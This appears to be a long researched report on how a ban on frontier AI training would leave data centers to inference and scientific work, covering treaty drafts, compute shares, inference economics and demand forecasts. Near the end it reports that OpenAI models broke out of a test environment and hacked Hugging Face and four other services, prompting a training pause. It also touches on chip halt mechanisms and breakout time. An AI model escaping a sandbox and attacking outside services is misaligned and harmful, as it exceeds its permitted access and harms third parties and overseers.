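# Restricting AI data centers to inference and scientific work: would it pay, and would it hold?

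## What would a ban on frontier training leave AI data centers free to do?

Several proposals for international limits on artificial intelligence would forbid companies to train more powerful models but let them keep using their existing data centers. The data centers could continue to serve today's chatbots, run climate simulations, or take on other work from an agreed list. This arrangement, called a permitted-use regime, is attractive because owners could comply and still earn something from their data centers. How much they could earn, and whether the data centers would stay on the permitted work, depend first on what the data centers do now and what the proposals would allow.

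### What a cluster does

A cluster is a large group of AI chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), wired together in one data center to work on one job. The UK government notes in an evidence paper on computing that GPUs were first made to render images and video and are now used for both AI and scientific computing. A cluster built for AI could therefore be given other work.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, divides AI's demand for power into training, which develops a model, and inference, which uses one. A model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, which change during training but not during inference.

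Training comes in stages. In pretraining, a developer has a new model repeatedly guess the next word in text from a large share of the public web, and adjusts its weights to improve the guesses. Post-training then prepares the model for use. In reinforcement learning, one post-training method, the developer might give the model programming exercises, test its answers, and adjust the weights to favor those that passed. Fine-tuning is post-training on a small scale, often for one customer, as when a hospital group adapts a finished model to the style of its discharge letters. Inference is running the model, as when a doctor in the group asks it to draft a letter.

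Anyone who wants to limit training needs a unit, and the usual one is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as one addition or multiplication. The total for a training run is roughly:

number of chips × top speed of each chip in FLOP per second × share of that speed in real use × seconds

A FLOP threshold caps the total amount of computation. A small cluster running for months can reach the same total as a huge one running for an hour.

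### The MIRI draft: a hard ceiling, with old models left running

The fullest treaty text came in November 2025 from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at all mental work. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted it for a coalition that the United States and China would lead. Its limits on training are these:

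| Training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval | up to 7.3 days | under 2 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, written approval from US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only | up to 2 years | up to 2.8 hours |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | over 2 years | over 2.8 hours |
| Further training of a pre-treaty model, above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited | over 73 days | over 17 minutes |

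The draft uses Nvidia's H100 chip as its standard of comparison. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Scher and colleagues give the times sixteen chips would take to perform 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, assuming low-precision arithmetic at half the chips' top speed. The other times are scaled in proportion.

The right-hand column is the one that matters to an owner. A training run on a cluster of 100,000 chips would reach the absolute ceiling in a morning. To fill a year with permitted training, the operator would need about 3,000 separate runs at the top of the monitored band, each with its own signed approval. The draft would still allow small-scale training, but that could not keep a big cluster busy.

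The ceiling is also lower than the compute used to train some models already in circulation. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B took about 5 × 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues deliberately set the ceiling low because better algorithms keep getting more out of each operation. They call their numbers a best guess.

The draft is fairly permissive about everything other than training. Countries would have 120 days to register every set of chips more powerful than sixteen H100s and move it into a declared, monitored facility. Large data centers could stay where they are and remain privately owned, doing non-AI work or running old models. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, much as cloud customers already do.

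There are also exceptions for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and other work that the coalition's Director-General judges safe, and these may go above 10²⁴. The United States and China could each veto an exception. An earlier version, If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies' *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, left the decision to a two-thirds vote of a fifteen-member council. Under the new rule, a single rival government could block anyone hoping to add a new line of business to the list.

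An owner that follows the rules could still lose some or all use of its chips. If inspectors cannot confirm that a site is doing only permitted work, its chips must stay off. The coalition's technical body could also slow the chips, or the links between them, to make training easier to distinguish from inference. Lenders would want to know how often chips would be kept off or slowed.

Scher and colleagues conceded in 2025 that governments would have to control inference as well as training if a model already existed whose use alone could cause a catastrophe, or one that could substantially automate AI research. In July 2026 Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads a forecasting group called the AI Futures Project, complained in an 80,000 Hours interview, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, that AI companies were automating their own jobs before everybody else's. The later a treaty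 banning frontier training arrives, the harder it will be to permit inference without conditions.

The halt would last until superintelligence can be developed safely, which could take decades. AI chips typically last a few years, so every machine now in service would wear out under the ban, leaving its owner with the building, the power connection and whatever replacement chips the coalition allowed. The draft would let the coalition cap chip production at a level that covers replacement and modest expansion for approved uses.

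### Plan A: shared audits and a moving ceiling

Kokotajlo's own group, the AI Futures Project, proposes a different approach in *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026). It is a year-by-year story of what the group thinks governments should do, rather than what it expects them to do. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, a contributor describes a plan in which the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, track down an estimated 98.5 percent of existing ones, and move them into licensed data centers that each side may audit. Owners would have to register and accept inspections. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the chips would eventually carry software that either government could use to halt them.

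Companies would still train and sell models in those data centers. The limit is on how capable the models may become, and both countries would raise it at the same time and rate. Kokotajlo separates the sites that serve customers from the sites that train models. The customer sites would run much as they do today, with customers' privacy intact, while the training sites would publish logs of what they do.

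What an owner may do therefore changes over the years. In *Executive summary*, the blogger hardlyworking1 describes a scenario in which countries first declare their computing and all new training stops, probably because inspectors restrict the machines to inference. After long negotiations, training resumes in the open. From the early 2030s companies train under a capability limit that rises over time, until capability stops at about the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s. This second stop lasts until around 2040, and it could continue indefinitely if nobody has worked out how to make stronger systems safe. Companies can keep deploying more copies of the permitted models throughout.

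So Plan A permits more kinds of work than the MIRI draft, and far more computing to do it with. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson estimates from the plan's figures that the world's stock of computing would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Investors would face a risk, however, because each power would build its new data centers where the other could destroy them if the deal collapsed. Countries would also keep computing equal to their pre-deal levels in "cold storage", where it would not be exposed to that threat. Chips in storage presumably earn nothing, so some owners of existing machines could do worse than the builders of new ones unless governments paid for the reserve.

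The rules are also loose. An online critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan has no procedure for deciding which uses of computing governments will permit. In the scenario, a dispute over one new training method reaches the American president and Xi Jinping, who bargain and threaten until they agree to ban it. A co-author of the plan replied that open research plus case-by-case bargaining would still improve on the present. That may be right, but case-by-case bargaining gives a data center owner less to plan around than a numerical limit in a treaty would. The critique also reports that only 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide could run consumer inference with a full guarantee that the provider keeps no data, which is a tight limit for a world that does most of its business through AI.

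The simplest form of a training ban is a fallback that the AI Futures Project calls Plan S, for shutdown. In the version Kokotajlo describes, existing models keep running and companies may build data centers to serve them, but nobody creates new models. He guesses that the following twenty years would still bring a transformation on the scale of the internet. Zvi's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* explains that the group does not recommend Plan S because its members think it would be unstable and hard to win support for. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* cites the group's estimate that the deal in Plan A, its own proposal, has a roughly 48 percent chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Kokotajlo also lists smaller first steps, including a much gentler rule that would require companies to use, say, 80 percent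 of their computing to serve customers and 20 percent for research.

### The work that remains

The obvious use for the freed machines is inference on existing models, since both schemes allow it and the chips already do it when they are not training. Inference includes both a chatbot answering a question and a software agent working through a task for hours.

Scientific simulation uses the equations of physics to compute how a storm, a reactor or a molecule behaves. It doesn't involve training a model, so it falls under the non-AI work that the MIRI draft would not restrict.

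Narrow scientific models are a less clear case. A model that predicts the shape of proteins or reads mammograms requires a training run, but it does only one job. Scher and colleagues want to allow such models, with carve-outs for those that exceed the thresholds.

Small-scale training includes most of the fine-tuning that businesses buy. Under the MIRI draft, a company could use up to 10²³ FLOP to adapt a pre-treaty model, which would take a thousand H100s about 28 hours on the assumptions above. The inspectors would have to approve anything over 10²² FLOP.

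Data centers could also do safety research, which includes testing models for dangerous abilities, looking inside them for hidden flaws, and trying out ways to keep them under control. The MIRI draft exempts safety evaluations. In Plan A, this research is the main purpose of the long stop in the 2030s, with vast numbers of expert-level AIs assigned to it, and it could use an enormous amount of computing. It has no obvious paying customer, however, so data centers would need governments or some kind of levy to fund it.

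### Why an offramp, and how much it has to pay

Governments could instead order the chips scrapped. Scher and colleagues recognize that this would lengthen breakout time, which is how long a compliant facility would need to resume the prohibited activity. A country that broke the agreement might need a decade or more to rebuild if the chips and the factories that make them were gone, but it could move quickly if the chips were still running old models. They accept the shorter breakout time in exchange for a treaty that countries might sign and that keeps useful AI running.

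The owners are a large part of that politics. CSIS's *The AI Power Surge* observes that data centers, like refineries, make their return by running day and night as close to full capacity as possible. Many of the machines belong to neoclouds, companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. They often buy the chips with debt, and they owe interest whether or not the chips are working. Some of their customers have signed take-or-pay contracts, which oblige them to pay for capacity even if they don't use it. If a rule idled the machines, lenders, neoclouds and customers would each try to shift the loss to someone else, and all would have a reason to fight the rule.

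In a small preview of this resistance, Nvidia successfully lobbied the American government to remove export controls on its chips, according to Davidson. An offramp would address only the financial part of the resistance. In a passage that hardlyworking1 quotes, Plan A predicts strong opposition from the leading AI companies even though the plan would let them keep selling, because it would stop them from accumulating power.

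Whether permitted work would bring in enough money depends on which of three standards it has to meet. The lowest is to cover the running costs of electricity, cooling, staff and repairs. The next is to also pay back the purchase price, with interest, before the chips wear out. The highest is to match the returns that investors expected from ever larger training runs and the more capable models they would produce.

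The gap between the first bar and the second is wide, since the yearly cost of AI hardware, spread over its life, vastly exceeds the cost of the electricity, according to the Institute for Progress' *Special compute zones*. Invented but simple numbers show the effect. Take a cluster that costs $1 billion, lasts five years and needs $100 million a year to run. If K is the purchase price, r the yearly rate of return and n the life in years, the owner must collect K × r / (1 − (1 + r)⁻ⁿ) each year on top of the running costs. Then:

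- covering running costs takes $100 million a year in revenue;
- recovering the outlay at 8 percent interest takes about $350 million;
- giving investors the 25 percent return they had hoped for takes about $472 million.

A cluster that brings in $200 million a year would stay switched on, because that is more than it costs to run. But the owner could not repay the lenders in full, and might have to sell the machines at a discount to someone who could run them at a profit.

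The third bar is higher than a 25 percent return suggests, because some of the investment is a bet on a market that does not exist yet. Kokotajlo estimates that automating the whole economy would be worth about $40 trillion a year. The MIRI draft would put that revenue out of reach for as long as it is in force. Plan A would leave much of it available, but companies would have to publish their algorithms, and Kokotajlo expects many equivalent AI products to compete for customers. An owner could then keep the machines busy and still earn a thin margin.

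## How much computing would be freed, and can it do other work?

The number of machines a ban would free depends on how much research it stops. A narrow ban would forbid only the final training runs that produce released models. A broad ban would cover all of a developer's research compute, including the experiments, data generation and trial runs that come before a final run.

### How developers divide their computing

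Most developers keep these figures private, but the research group Epoch AI has estimated some from company filings and press reports. It estimates that Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on research compute and about $2.7 billion on inference in 2025, so research took about 60 percent of the two combined. Epoch based the inference figure on reports of Anthropic's revenue and profit margin, and calls its estimates for the company somewhat speculative.

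OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and about $2 billion on inference, so research took roughly 70 percent. By 2025 the split was close to even, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). OpenAI's accounts for 2025 are roughly consistent with this. TechSpot reports that $10.59 billion of the company's research and development budget went to Microsoft, a major supplier of its computing, while the cost of revenue, much of it probably inference, was $7.5 billion. If both sums were spent entirely on computing, research took 59 percent of the total.

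Final training runs use a small part of research compute, because a company tries many ideas before it commits to one. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that these runs took about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, or roughly $500 million. The shares were 12 percent at Z.ai and 23 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese developers that went public in January 2026. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on a guess about one video model, and it falls to about 12 percent if that model's family is excluded.

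### From five developers to the world

Epoch AI counts chips in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that could do the same amount of 8-bit arithmetic. Its middle estimates for the end of 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta's Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, the AI arm of Elon Musk's SpaceX. The total is 6.1 million. These estimates are very uncertain. DeepMind, for example, could have had anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million.

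The world had perhaps 16 million H100-equivalents in operation at the time, according to the main estimate in Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The five developers therefore used about 38 percent of the world total. The estimate of 16 million assumes that chips start work three months after they are sold. If they take six months, the world total drops to 12 million and the five developers' share rises to about half.

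Multiplying the shares together gives a rough size for each ban, using a research share of 50 to 60 percent and putting a tenth of that in final runs:

| Ban | Share of the five developers' computing | Share of world AI computing | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow: final runs only | 5–6% | about 2% | 0.3–0.4 million |
| Broad: all research compute | 50–60% | 19–23% | 3.1–3.7 million |

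If the five developers used half of the world's computing, the broad ban would displace up to 30 percent of it. The narrow ban would free little more computing than one large data center has. Colossus 1, a SpaceX site in Memphis, has about 276,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). The broad ban would free about a dozen times as much.

A narrow ban would probably free far more than 2 percent in practice. Companies pay for experiments because they expect to use the results in a new model, so many experiments would lose their purpose if nobody could carry out the final run. Some would continue, such as work on making existing models cheaper to run. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues is closer to the broad ban, since its limits apply to experiments as well as final runs.

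The other half or more of the world's AI computing would be less affected. Epoch AI suggests it goes to smaller developers, to companies that run freely downloadable models, and to systems for images, biology, robotics and recommendations. Meta, for instance, uses large models to choose what appears in Instagram feeds. Some of these users also train models, so a strict FLOP threshold would free some machines that the table leaves out.

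### What changed in 2026

Both companies now spend far more. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure expense was $18.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $4.4 billion a year earlier, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*. That total combines research and inference, but the split can be roughly estimated from revenue, which was $33.2 billion over the same months. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) considers gross margins between 40 and 80 percent for the company. If inference is the main cost of sales, a 40 percent margin is no longer possible, because inference would have cost more than Anthropic spent on all its computing. Research would have taken about 29 percent of the computing budget at a 60 percent margin, and about 65 percent at an 80 percent margin.

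OpenAI may be shifting its computing back toward research. Epoch AI reports that the company has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, and Sacra gives a projection of $14.1 billion for inference. That would leave about 72 percent for research and other uses, although the two figures may not count the same things.

The leading developers are also taking a larger share of the world's chips. Epoch AI expects the world's stock of AI computing to roughly triple in 2026 and the computing of OpenAI and Anthropic to roughly quadruple. If the other three developers grow at the world rate, the five would end the year with about 44 percent of the total. With research at half to two-thirds of their use, a broad ban would then displace 22 to 30 percent of world AI computing, or 11 to 14 million H100-equivalents. That percentage is only a little higher than a year earlier, but owners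 would have to find new work for three or four times as much computing.

### Why inference uses a chip differently

Training and inference strain different parts of a chip. The two limits are arithmetic speed and memory bandwidth, which is how much data the chip can fetch from memory each second.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training the text already exists, so a chip can fetch a weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. Arithmetic is then usually the limit. When a model writes an answer, it cannot start on the tenth token until it has the ninth, so the chip must fetch the weights again for each one. That puts a ceiling on its speed:

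tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

An H100 can read 3.35 trillion bytes a second from memory. If a model has 70 billion one-byte weights, all of which must be read for each token, the chip can write at most 48 tokens a second for one user. Each token takes about two operations per weight, so the chip's arithmetic units could in principle handle 14,000 tokens a second. With a single user, they would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

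Operators reduce the waste by serving many users together, so that the chip fetches each weight once and uses it to compute every user's next token. Processing a user's prompt also makes good use of the arithmetic units, because all the words are available from the start.

Memory bandwidth also affects how useful a freed chip is. Epoch AI's totals count Amazon's Trainium2, which Anthropic uses in large numbers, as two-thirds of an H100. But the Trainium2 has nearly nine-tenths of the H100's memory bandwidth, so it should be better at generating answers than the totals suggest.

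Much of the computing that a ban would free is already inference. Generating artificial training data means running a model, and so does most of reinforcement learning, because the model has to attempt each task many times. Denain and Wu call reinforcement learning "inference-heavy". The machines that do this work could switch to serving paying customers with few changes.

### A training rack moved to inference

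Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack holds 72 chips with very fast links between them, so they can act almost as one machine. Together they have about 13 trillion bytes of memory, can read 576 trillion bytes a second from it, and can do about 360 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second.

Suppose the rack has been training a model, and its owner now wants to serve a finished model to 1,000 users at once. The finished model has 500 billion weights of one byte each. The chips must also keep a running record of each conversation, called a cache, and read it for every new token. Say each cache takes 5 billion bytes.

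- The weights take up 0.5 trillion bytes and the caches 5 trillion, so everything fits in memory.
- To write one more token for every user, the chips read all 5.5 trillion bytes, which takes just under a hundredth of a second.
- Each user can therefore receive about 105 tokens a second, and the rack can write about 105,000 in total.
- Writing them takes about 29 percent of the rack's arithmetic speed.

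With only one user, the rack could generate about 1,140 tokens a second, so sharing the weights raises its output about ninetyfold. The gain from adding users eventually levels off. With 2,000 users, the total would rise only to about 110,000 tokens a second, because the chips would spend nearly all their time reading caches. Each user would also wait almost twice as long.

These figures are upper limits, and a real rack would generate fewer tokens because its chips also process prompts and spend time exchanging data with each other. But many recent models use only some of their weights for each token, which raises the limits. The owner has paid for more arithmetic capacity than this job needs, but the rack can do the job without new hardware.

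### Networks and location

A large training run also needs an expensive network between racks. Each chip uses its own share of the text to calculate how the weights should change, and then the chips combine their results before the next step. For a model with 500 billion weights, that can mean exchanging around a trillion bytes at every step. One slow link or chip delays the whole cluster.

The rack in the example above holds a complete copy of the model, so it does not need to exchange data with other racks. It sends out about 105,000 tokens a second, which is less than a megabyte of text and could be carried by an ordinary office connection. Some operators use the faster network for inference, either to spread a very large model over several machines or to read prompts on one rack and write answers on another. But most of an owner's spending on the network, perhaps 10 to 20 percent of the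 hardware cost, would earn little under a ban. Inspectors could also slow down or remove the faster network to make training harder.

Developers often put training clusters where land and power are cheap, which can be far from users. That distance matters little for most inference. A signal takes about 20 milliseconds to travel 2,000 kilometers through glass fiber and back, which a chatbot user would hardly notice. The delay matters even less for an agent that works on a task for hours. Live voice calls and robot control are harder to serve from far away, and some customers need their data to stay in a particular country. Outages may be a bigger problem. A training run can restart from its last saved copy after a power cut, but paying customers expect the service to stay up, so some sites would need more backup equipment.

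### The precision problem

Many climate and physics simulations use double precision, which stores each number in 64 bits and keeps about 16 significant digits. AI works well with much less precise numbers, often of 8 bits or fewer.

The extra digits matter when a program adds up many small changes. Suppose a climate model stores a temperature of 288 kelvin, about 15°C, in 32 bits. Near that value, the stored number can change only in increments of about 0.00003 degrees. If the air warms by 0.00001 degrees in one time step, the computer rounds the result back to 288. After 10,000 such steps, the model has lost a tenth of a degree of warming. With 64 bits, the error would be negligible.

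Chip designers have limited space on each chip, and AI customers gain nothing from double precision. Nvidia cut it back sharply in its B300, as its published top speeds show:

| Nvidia chip | First sold | 64-bit operations per second | 8-bit operations per second | Bytes fetched per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 2022 | 67 trillion | 2,000 trillion | 3.35 trillion |
| B200 | 2024 | about 40 trillion | about 4,500 trillion | 8 trillion |
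| B300 | 2025 | about 1.3 trillion | about 4,500 trillion | 8 trillion |

The B300's top speed in double precision is about a fiftieth of the H100's. It can fetch a trillion 64-bit numbers a second but do only 1.3 operations on each, and a typical simulation needs several. Owners of the newest machines would therefore find it hardest to switch to double-precision simulation, while an H100 cluster too old for frontier training could do it well.

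Programmers can get around part of the problem. The European weather center ECMWF moved its forecasts to 32-bit numbers in 2021 after checking where it could safely drop digits. Software can also imitate a 64-bit multiplication with many low-precision ones. This works best for programs that mostly multiply large tables of numbers, as some chemistry programs do. It helps much less with climate models, which mostly do small calculations on neighboring points of a grid.

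### Colossus: a training site that became a rental

The closest thing to a test of the switch to inference took place in Memphis in 2026. Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, had built Colossus 1 to train its Grok models. In May, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole site, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. Anthropic said it would use the new capacity for Claude Pro and Claude Max subscribers, which means inference, according to the announcement quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. It also planned to relax the usage limits that customers had been reaching.

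SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for its own models. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that engineers ran into delays when they tried to connect the site to two other campuses more than ten miles away. A signal takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second to travel ten miles of fiber. A Claude subscriber would not notice such a delay, but it can slow a training run in which the chips exchange results at every step. The site also had an aging network and several generations of chips.

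The Tom's Hardware article *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* mostly attributes the system's inefficiency to its mix of chips, drawing on a report by the South Korean broker Mirae Asset Securities. Mirae counted about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 newer GB200s. In training, the fast chips had to wait for the slow ones, and xAI reportedly got only 11 percent of the hardware's theoretical speed, compared with 40 percent or more at Meta and Google.

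The mixture of chips can explain only a small part of that gap. H100s and H200s do arithmetic at the same speed, and a GB200 is about two and a half times as fast. If every chip had slowed to the speed of an H100, the cluster would have lost about an eighth of its capacity. The network, the software or a shortage of work for Grok must explain much more of it. None of these problems would be as serious for Anthropic, which could run separate copies of Claude on different groups of chips.

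By June, Anthropic was to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for about 325,000 chips across Colossus 1 and its larger successor, Colossus 2. Google agreed to pay $920 million a month from October for about 110,000 chips, which it described as "bridge capacity" for its business product Gemini Enterprise, according to The Next Web. Fortune (2026) calculated that the two contracts could bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a third tenant, Reflection AI, will pay $150 million a month. Reflection develops its own models, so it may well use the chips for training, which a ban would stop.

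Anthropic then expanded its rental. According to *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic's October filing with the US securities regulator describes payments of about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered everything, and up to $120.5 billion in total.

The rentals are good evidence that the hardware can switch to other work, but weaker evidence about what a ban would do to the total amount of research. Anthropic has software that moves jobs between Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD chips, according to *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026). If it serves more customers from Memphis, it can use its other machines for research. The software would also make it easier for Anthropic to adapt to a ban, but it took years of investment to build, and smaller owners may have nothing like it.

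The rent also reflects a shortage. In June SpaceX told the regulator that it could easily find other customers if Anthropic left, because advanced AI computing was scarce. Epoch AI suspects that Anthropic is paying a large premium. A broad ban would relieve the shortage, and Anthropic could then serve its subscribers from machines it had previously used for research. Either company can end the agreements on 90 days' notice once the fixed periods expire in January and March 2027. SpaceX could therefore lose its largest tenant just as other owners began looking for tenants.

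### What happened to Ethereum's graphics cards

On September 15, 2022, many owners of graphics cards lost the cards' main source of income when the cryptocurrency Ethereum changed how it kept its records secure. Until then, people called miners had raced to solve puzzles on millions of these cards, and the network paid them in new coins. Under the new system, people put down coins as a deposit instead.

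Miners first tried other coins. Just before the switch, Ethereum's miners were making about 900 trillion guesses a second. Ethereum Classic, a smaller currency that used nearly the same puzzle, rose from roughly 60 trillion to a peak of around 300 trillion within a day or so, an increase equal to about a quarter of Ethereum's old activity. But Ethereum Classic paid out the same number of coins however many miners took part, so each newcomer reduced everyone's earnings. Many miners were soon earning less than their electricity cost, and much of the new activity disappeared within weeks. Owners switched off many of the remaining cards or sold them, often to video game players. Nobody has a full count, but only a small fraction seems to have moved into AI or other rented computing.

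The equipment was part of the reason. Ethereum's puzzle depended on memory bandwidth, much as inference does, so the cards had some use for AI. But most had only 8 to 12 gigabytes of memory, too little for a large model. Miners connected the cards through very slow links and put them in cheap buildings with little backup power. Nvidia's license for its consumer cards also forbade their use in data centers, except for cryptocurrency.

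CoreWeave, now one of the largest neoclouds, was the main exception. It started in 2017 as an Ethereum miner called Atlantic Crypto and began renting out computing in 2019, three years before the switch. By 2022 it had customers in film effects and AI, and the software to run a cloud service. It also bought new data-center chips, including H100s, just before demand for them rose sharply. Its revenue rose from $16 million in 2022 to $229 million in 2023 and $1.9 billion in 2024. Most of that money came from chips it had bought for AI, so CoreWeave is a better example of a company changing its business than of one reusing its old machines.

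Owners of AI clusters would start in a much stronger position than the miners did, because their data-center chips have plenty of memory and many already run inference. But after a ban they would all be looking for other work at once, as the miners were. The miners' second choice was a market with a fixed amount of money to share out, whereas demand for inference can grow when prices fall. That gives cluster owners a better chance, provided demand grows fast enough to absorb millions of chips.

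## Is there enough demand for inference to fill the freed machines?

A broad ban at the end of 2026 would free computing power equal to 11 to 14 million H100s. A GB200 rack equals about 180 H100s and, in the worked example above, could serve 1,000 users at once. At that rate, the freed machines could generate text for 61 to 78 million users at once, around the clock.

Whether demand for inference would fill the freed machines depends mostly on software agents, because chatbots alone would not use all the capacity. ChatGPT has more than 900 million weekly users, according to The Next Web, but a typical user reads a few answers and leaves. If the freed machines served only those users, they could generate more than 600,000 tokens a day for each one, the length of several novels. An agent uses far more computing because it can generate tokens for hours, and one person can run several at once.

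### How fast use is growing

Coding is the largest market for agents so far. OpenAI's coding product, Codex, had 2 million weekly users in March 2026, four times as many as at the start of the year, according to TBPN Digest (2026). That was only about one for every 450 ChatGPT users.

Anthropic, which sells mainly to businesses and programmers, has grown even faster. Live in the Future (2026) gives its annualized revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) as $9 billion at the end of 2025, $47 billion in May and $65 billion by the end of July. That is growth of about 33 percent a month over the seven months, but only about 18 percent a month from May to July. Investors expected the company to end the year at $100 billion to $120 billion, which would require growth of 9 to 13 percent a month from July. Even at 9 percent a month, revenue would nearly triple in a year.

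Revenue is only a rough guide to volume because prices change. Token counts measure it more directly, and Google has published some of the largest. It processed 9.7 trillion tokens a month in April 2024, 480 trillion a year later, and more than 1.3 quadrillion by October 2025. But Google's total includes the text users send, the hidden reasoning models write before they answer, and the free summaries at the top of search results. Much of that takes little computing to process or earns nothing directly.

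Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimated in November 2026 that capacity for agent work had grown 4.6 times in a year, while raw 8-bit computing had grown 2.6 times. The first figure comes from a new index that includes memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic, and newer chips have improved most in memory and links. An owner who counts only H100-equivalents will therefore underestimate how much agent work a new machine can do and how much demand is needed to fill it.

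Epoch's number measures what the hardware could do, including the hardware used to train models. But if the share of machines doing inference stayed about the same, and those machines stayed busy, customer demand for agent work must also have grown about 4.6 times. The evidence from 2026 mostly points to a hardware shortage, so demand probably kept up.

Rental prices are part of that evidence. An H100 rented for as much as $8 an hour during the 2023 shortage and for roughly $2 to $3 in 2025. Google's contract with SpaceX comes to about $11.50 per chip per hour. Anthropic's June contract averages about $5.30, but most of the chips it covers are the older ones at Colossus 1. If Anthropic pays Google's rate for its 105,000 or so chips at Colossus 2, it pays about $2.30 an hour for each chip at Colossus 1. That split is a guess, but it suggests that a three- or four-year-old design could still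 rent for about the 2025 price, even with much better chips on the market.

Some of the growth in demand for inference comes from AI developers. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at customer prices, had recently been doubling roughly every month. A broad ban would remove much of this demand, because researchers who cannot train new models have less for their agents to do. Inference and training are also hard to separate in the figures. According to Muppidi of The Information, Peter Hoeschele, who runs OpenAI's Stargate data center team, told an audience that the company's models now ideally run and train all the time.

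### Forecasts for 2030

In April 2025, McKinsey's middle case projected that AI data centers would need 156 gigawatts of power by 2030, about 3.5 times as much as in 2025. Its low and high cases projected 78 and 205 gigawatts of new capacity. The middle case assumed that businesses would find valuable uses for AI and that companies would use any savings from more efficient models to do more with AI. In that case, power grows by about 28 percent a year. If chips also do about 40 percent more work per watt each year, as they have in recent years, computing grows by a factor of about 1.8 a year.

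OpenAI's own forecast implies a similar rate. In February 2026 the company told investors to expect more than $280 billion of revenue in 2030, with businesses and consumers contributing about equally. Revenue was about $13 billion in 2025, so it would have to multiply by about 1.8 each year. In November 2025 the bank HSBC forecast that OpenAI would have about 3 billion users by 2030. That is a little over three times the present number, so most of the growth in revenue would have to come from people paying more or using the products more heavily.

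Both rates are well below what the industry achieved in 2026. Earlier forecasts for these companies were also too low. In 2024, OpenAI forecast $11.6 billion of revenue for 2025, and it beat that by more than $1 billion. In early 2025, Anthropic's base case for 2027 was $12 billion of revenue, and its optimistic case was $34.5 billion. It took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, so it will have passed the optimistic case a year early.

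OpenAI and Anthropic are the two most successful AI companies, though, and a check on the ones that failed would look worse. Forecasters have also badly overestimated demand for computing infrastructure before. In the late 1990s, telephone companies laid fiber because they believed internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, or growing more than twelvefold a year. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko and his colleague Kerry Coffman found that it was roughly doubling each year. Even with such fast growth, much of the fiber lay unused for years.

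All of these AI forecasts also assume that models keep improving, which a ban would prevent.

### What happened when OpenAI paused training

OpenAI twice stopped part of its training in 2026 for safety reasons. In July, its models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, along with four other services. OpenAI then halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models meant for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, says that the largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were many other jobs involving Astra, a model it had not yet released. Forlini's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs and work on customer products continued.

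OpenAI released Astra in early September, first to a handful of business customers and then to paying subscribers, and within days the company ran short of machines. On September 10 it stopped accepting new customers for its $200-a-month plan, which allowed 20 times as much use as the plan below it. The head of product, Thibault Sottiaux, called demand "unprecedented" and said this plan put the most strain on the company's systems (Osmonbekov 2026, *OpenAI has paused its $200 ChatGPT sign-ups*). Astra can operate a desktop computer by itself and uses up a subscriber's allowance faster than the previous model did. When it closed sign-ups, OpenAI had already paused some internal training runs (Siddiqui 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*).

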